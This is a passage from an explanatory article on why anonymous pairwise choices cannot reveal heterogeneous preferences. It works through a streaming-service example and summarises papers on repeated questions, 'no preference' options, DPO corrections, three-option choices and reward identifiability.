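- The average preference, *μ*, is the mean of *m(z)* across people.
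- The persistent disagreement, *τ*, is the variance of *m(z)* across people. It measures how much people differ from each other and leaves out the variation in one person's answers.
- The share without a strict preference, *α*, is the mean of *a(z)* across people.

When the form forces an answer, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The probability of picking the thriller is then (1 + *μ*)/2. Neither *τ* nor *α* appears in this formula, so anonymous choices determine only the average preference, however many the service collects. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

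*α* ≤ 1 − |*μ*| and *τ* ≤ 1 − *α* − *μ*².

An uneven result narrows these ranges but still fits very different populations. If 70% of answers favour the thriller, *μ* is 0.4. Everyone might pick the thriller 70% of the time, which makes *τ* zero. Or 70% of people might always pick it and the others never do, which makes *τ* 0.84. Or 40% might firmly prefer it while the other 60% don't care, which makes *α* 0.6 and *τ* 0.24. Any test that uses only anonymous choices to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

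People with no preference between two titles may not choose each equally often. If nobody has a preference but 70% of people choose whichever title comes first, a service that always lists the thriller first will infer a preference that doesn't exist. Randomising the order would fix this particular error.

### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

One remedy is to ask some people the same question twice. The product of two answers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. For two different people, the average product is *μ*². For one person asked twice, it is the average of *m(z)*², which equals *μ*² + *τ*. Therefore

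disagreement between two people = (1 − *μ*²)/2,

disagreement within one person = (1 − *μ*² − *τ*)/2.

The gap between them is *τ*/2, so doubling the gap gives the persistent disagreement. The table applies this to the even split.

| Population | *τ* | *α* | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
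| No preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Repeats reveal the two camps but can't separate random choice from a lack of preference. A "no preference" button can, because the share of people who press it is *α*. The button alone can't distinguish random choice from two camps, so the service needs both repeats and the button to determine all three quantities.

### Averaging, personalising or asking

Saravanan and colleagues turn these quantities into a rule with two thresholds that the designers choose:

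1. If *α* is above its threshold, ask for more information or hold off from deciding.
2. If *α* is low but *τ* is above its threshold, personalise.
3. If both are low, treat the disagreement as noise and average the answers.

The rule works only if *α* and *τ* are interpreted correctly. People may press "no preference" because they like both titles equally, can't compare them or don't want to answer. A follow-up question helps if the viewer means "it depends who's watching", but wastes their time if either title would do. Persistent disagreement may also reflect different understandings of the question rather than different tastes. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine which explanation is correct in either case.

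This is a workshop paper, and its tests use only synthetic data. In the main simulation, each question had 512 anonymous choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with the "no preference" option. With anonymous choices alone, the rule picked the right action about as often as chance. Adding repeated pairs let it identify when to personalise, and adding answers with the "no preference" option let it identify when to ask, but it needed both to identify all three actions reliably. The researchers generated the data from the models in their proofs, so the results show that the estimates work when the assumptions hold, not that people behave this way.

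The formal guarantee also requires far more data than the simulation used. For one question with the simulated values, 95% confidence in the right action requires about 36,000 anonymous choices, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the button. A large service could collect this much data for a popular pair of titles, but not from a single household.

### The same viewer on different evenings

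In the model, a person's hidden type stays the same between repeats. That assumption fails for the viewer who is with a child in 30% of sessions if the service asks again on another evening. The viewer always picks the thriller over the cartoon when alone and never with the child, so two answers from different evenings disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If every account is like this, answers from two different accounts also disagree 42% of the time. The gap between the two rates is zero, so under the rule the service should average, even though the viewer has two stable goals.

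If the service asks twice in one sitting, before anyone comes or goes, the two answers always match. The gap is then 42 percentage points, *τ* is 0.84, and under the rule the service should personalise. It has to adapt to the session, because a long-term profile would look the same for every account.

A service can ask the same question twice in one sitting and again on different evenings to find out which kind of adaptation it needs. Suppose half of its accounts belong to adults who always choose the thriller, and the other half are like the viewer's. Answers from two random accounts disagree 25.5% of the time, answers from one account on different evenings disagree 21% of the time, and answers from one sitting never disagree. Lasting differences between accounts therefore add 4.5 percentage points of disagreement, and changes between evenings account for the other 21. A better long-term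 profile could address only the smaller part.

Repeating a question in one sitting can mislead the service, because people remember what they just said. If someone chooses at random but copies their first answer from memory half of the time, their two answers will differ 25% of the time instead of 50%. The service would then estimate a *τ* of 0.5 even though the person has no lasting preference. Asking about a different but similar pair of titles the second time would reduce the effect of memory.

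### The best average is also out of reach

A service that can't tell the goals apart might instead recommend the title with the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't always reveal that title when people choose without error. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025) proved the same for anonymous comparisons under any rule that makes the probability of a choice change continuously with the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry model is one such rule, so a service that knows people follow it in each situation still can't always identify the title.

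If the viewer follows the Bradley-Terry rule in each situation, they pick the thriller over the documentary 60% of the time alone and 7% of the time with the child, or 44% overall. On average, the documentary is worth 0.50 more to them. A second viewer watches with friends in 30% of sessions. This viewer values the documentary 1.37 more than the thriller when alone, but values the thriller 5 more than the documentary when with friends. They also pick the thriller 44% of the time overall, but the thriller is worth 0.54 more to them on average.

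Anonymous comparisons determine the Borda ranking, but that ranking can change with the mix of options that people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards behind 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that a different mix could change the ranking in 306 of them.

They also prove that most practical estimation methods can't learn from anonymous data how much the difference in reward varies between types of people. Two comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate this. The comparisons can be about different options, because a model trained on many such pairs can predict how often one person would give the same answer twice. For the viewer's thriller and cartoon, the probability of picking the thriller twice in one sitting is 0.7. Subtracting the square of the overall probability of picking it gives 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21, the variance in the choice probability.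 The *τ* of 0.84 is four times this variance only because Saravanan and colleagues code answers as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1.

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the responses in the middle, although responses on either side had higher average rewards. The corrected version favoured the responses with higher average rewards. The correction is an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the highest average reward.

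A developer could get an answer from every type of person to every question. Shirali and colleagues found a training method that uses these answers to learn the policy that is best on average, but it uses only the questions on which every type agrees. They prove that, with more than three types and the Bradley-Terry rule, any direct method of this kind that is guaranteed to learn that policy has to discard the disagreements.

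One experiment simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained only on comparisons where all three types agreed matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. To build the dataset, the researchers drew new answers to each question until all three types agreed, which would be impractical with real raters. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data, but the developer would have to know each rater's type or infer it reliably.

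### Choosing among three titles

Another remedy is to offer people more than two options at a time. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider two equally common types of people with exactly opposite tastes. Across the whole group, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever those tastes are and however strong. Seeing each person choose once between two options therefore can't reveal the types, even with infinitely many people.

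Anonymous choices among three options can distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from users with no preferences. Suppose half the users value the thriller at 1, the documentary at 0 and the cartoon at −1, and the other half have the reverse values. If each user picks a title with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, the shares are 38%, 24% and 38%. If users had no preferences and chose at random, each title would get a third. Stronger tastes would lower the documentary's share further, to about 5% with values of 3, 0 and −3.

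The general proof comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox, Kim and colleagues. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people. If infinitely many people each choose once from at least three options, their choices identify the distribution of weights. The proof also requires that the features vary continuously around zero, which a finite catalogue can only approximate, and that the options offered do not depend on the person's type. A recommender usually violates this last condition because it uses past behaviour to decide what each person sees. To meet it, the recommender would need to show some randomly chosen rows.

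Several choices between pairs can also identify one person's weights if the pairs are varied enough. But the number of different pairs has to grow with the number of features, so a detailed reward function needs many answers from each person.

Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximisation to find the types and produce a separate model for each. They tested the method on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made a single choice between phrases describing behaviour. The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

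| Method | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types inferred from two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types supplied | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options improved accuracy for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below that of the models trained with the true types. Accuracy was also slightly worse for the third personality. Some of the gain may come from each answer containing more information, since picking one phrase out of three rejects two alternatives instead of one.

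A second test simulated people from four countries who each answered 32 two-option questions. Inferring the types was more accurate than using a single model for two countries and less accurate for the other two. Chidambaram and colleagues caution that their method depends on its starting point, and that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into a few types.

### Goals without names

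Suppose a service identifies two goals on the viewer's account, one favouring thrillers in 70% of sessions and one favouring cartoons in 30%. The choices don't show that the first goal applies when the viewer is alone and the second when they are with a child. The numbering is also arbitrary, since swapping goal 1 and goal 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by testing every learned model on each known group and keeping the best score. A service can't do this unless it already has some data from known groups.

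The system can recommend titles without naming the goals, because it only has to infer from tonight's behaviour which goal applies and rank titles by that goal. Names matter when the service attaches an outside rule to a goal, such as hiding violent trailers when a child is present. If the service retrains its model every night, the child's cartoon goal may be number 2 on Monday and number 1 on Tuesday. A rule tied to number 2 would then hide the trailers from the parent watching alone and show them to the child.

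Matching each new set of goals to the previous set by the titles each goal ranks highest would keep the numbering stable, but it wouldn't show whether the cartoon goal belongs to a parent with a child or to an adult who loves animation. To tell them apart, the service needs a few sessions in which the viewer says who is watching. These labels would act as an anchor, much as "See less often" did on Twitter.

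### Behaviour that any goal could explain

Repeated choices, "no preference" buttons and longer menus all provide more data on behaviour, but some ambiguity remains even if a system can predict behaviour perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*.

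Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Suppose a viewer always picks the thriller when alone. At least three explanations predict the same choices: the viewer likes thrillers and chooses well, hates thrillers and reliably picks the title they like least, or doesn't care what they watch and plays thrillers out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simpler explanations doesn't help identify the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both leaves behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so "likes thrillers and chooses well" is about as simple as its opposite. Explanations like pure habit are among the simplest, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's biases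 would probably take a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim without proving it.

Practical systems avoid the absurd explanations by assuming a choice rule, but a milder form of the problem remains. Under the exponential rule, choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward multiplied by the person's consistency, *β*. If *β* is 1 in both situations, the thriller is worth 0.4 more than the documentary when the viewer is alone and 2.6 less with the child, so the documentary is better on average. But parents may choose more carefully for a child than for themselves. If *β* is 6.5 with the child, the thriller is worth only 0.4 less there, which makes it better on average by 0.16, although every choice probability is the same.

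Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

If we assume that people usually pick what they like, we can rule out that the viewer hates thrillers. If we assume that the viewer chooses with equal care in both situations, we can determine how much they value watching the thriller with the child, but this stronger assumption may be false. Other data can replace some of these assumptions but require new ones. For example, asking whether the viewer enjoyed the thriller would distinguish liking from habit, as long as they answer honestly and remember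 correctly.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

A service doesn't need to remove the ambiguity if every reward function that fits its data leads to the same decision. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible under several common kinds of data, even with unlimited data, and compare this with how precisely the reward must be known for each task.

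Comparisons, for example, don't change if we subtract 3 from every title's value in the sessions with the child. Every title's average value falls by 0.9, so the documentary still comes first. But a service that picks the title with the highest worst-case value would switch from the documentary to the cartoon. The documentary's worst case is originally the highest, at 0.6, but after the subtraction the worst cases are −5.0 for the thriller, −2.4 for the documentary and −2.0 for the cartoon. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a rule must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant, if it combines the rewards for each option separately and gives the same ranking for all rewards that fit the comparisons.

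Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem while still protecting the worst-served type. They minimise the largest regret, measuring each type against its own best option. For the viewer, the largest regret is 3.0 for the thriller, 0.8 for the cartoon and 0.4 for the documentary. Subtracting 3 from every value with the child doesn't change these numbers, because the best option falls by the same amount as the others.

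Whether the remaining ambiguity matters also depends on what the service knows about the session. Suppose it knows all the viewer's values except *x*, the thriller's value when the child is there, and knows only that the thriller ranks last in that situation. If the service can tell that the child is there, it doesn't need *x*, because the cartoon is the best choice regardless. If it can't tell, the thriller is worth 0.7 + 0.3*x* on average and beats the documentary only when *x* is above about −0.33. Even then, the service doesn't need the exact value of *x*. If the viewer says that a thriller in front of the child would do more harm than a thriller alone does good, *x* is below −1, so the documentary is the right choice.
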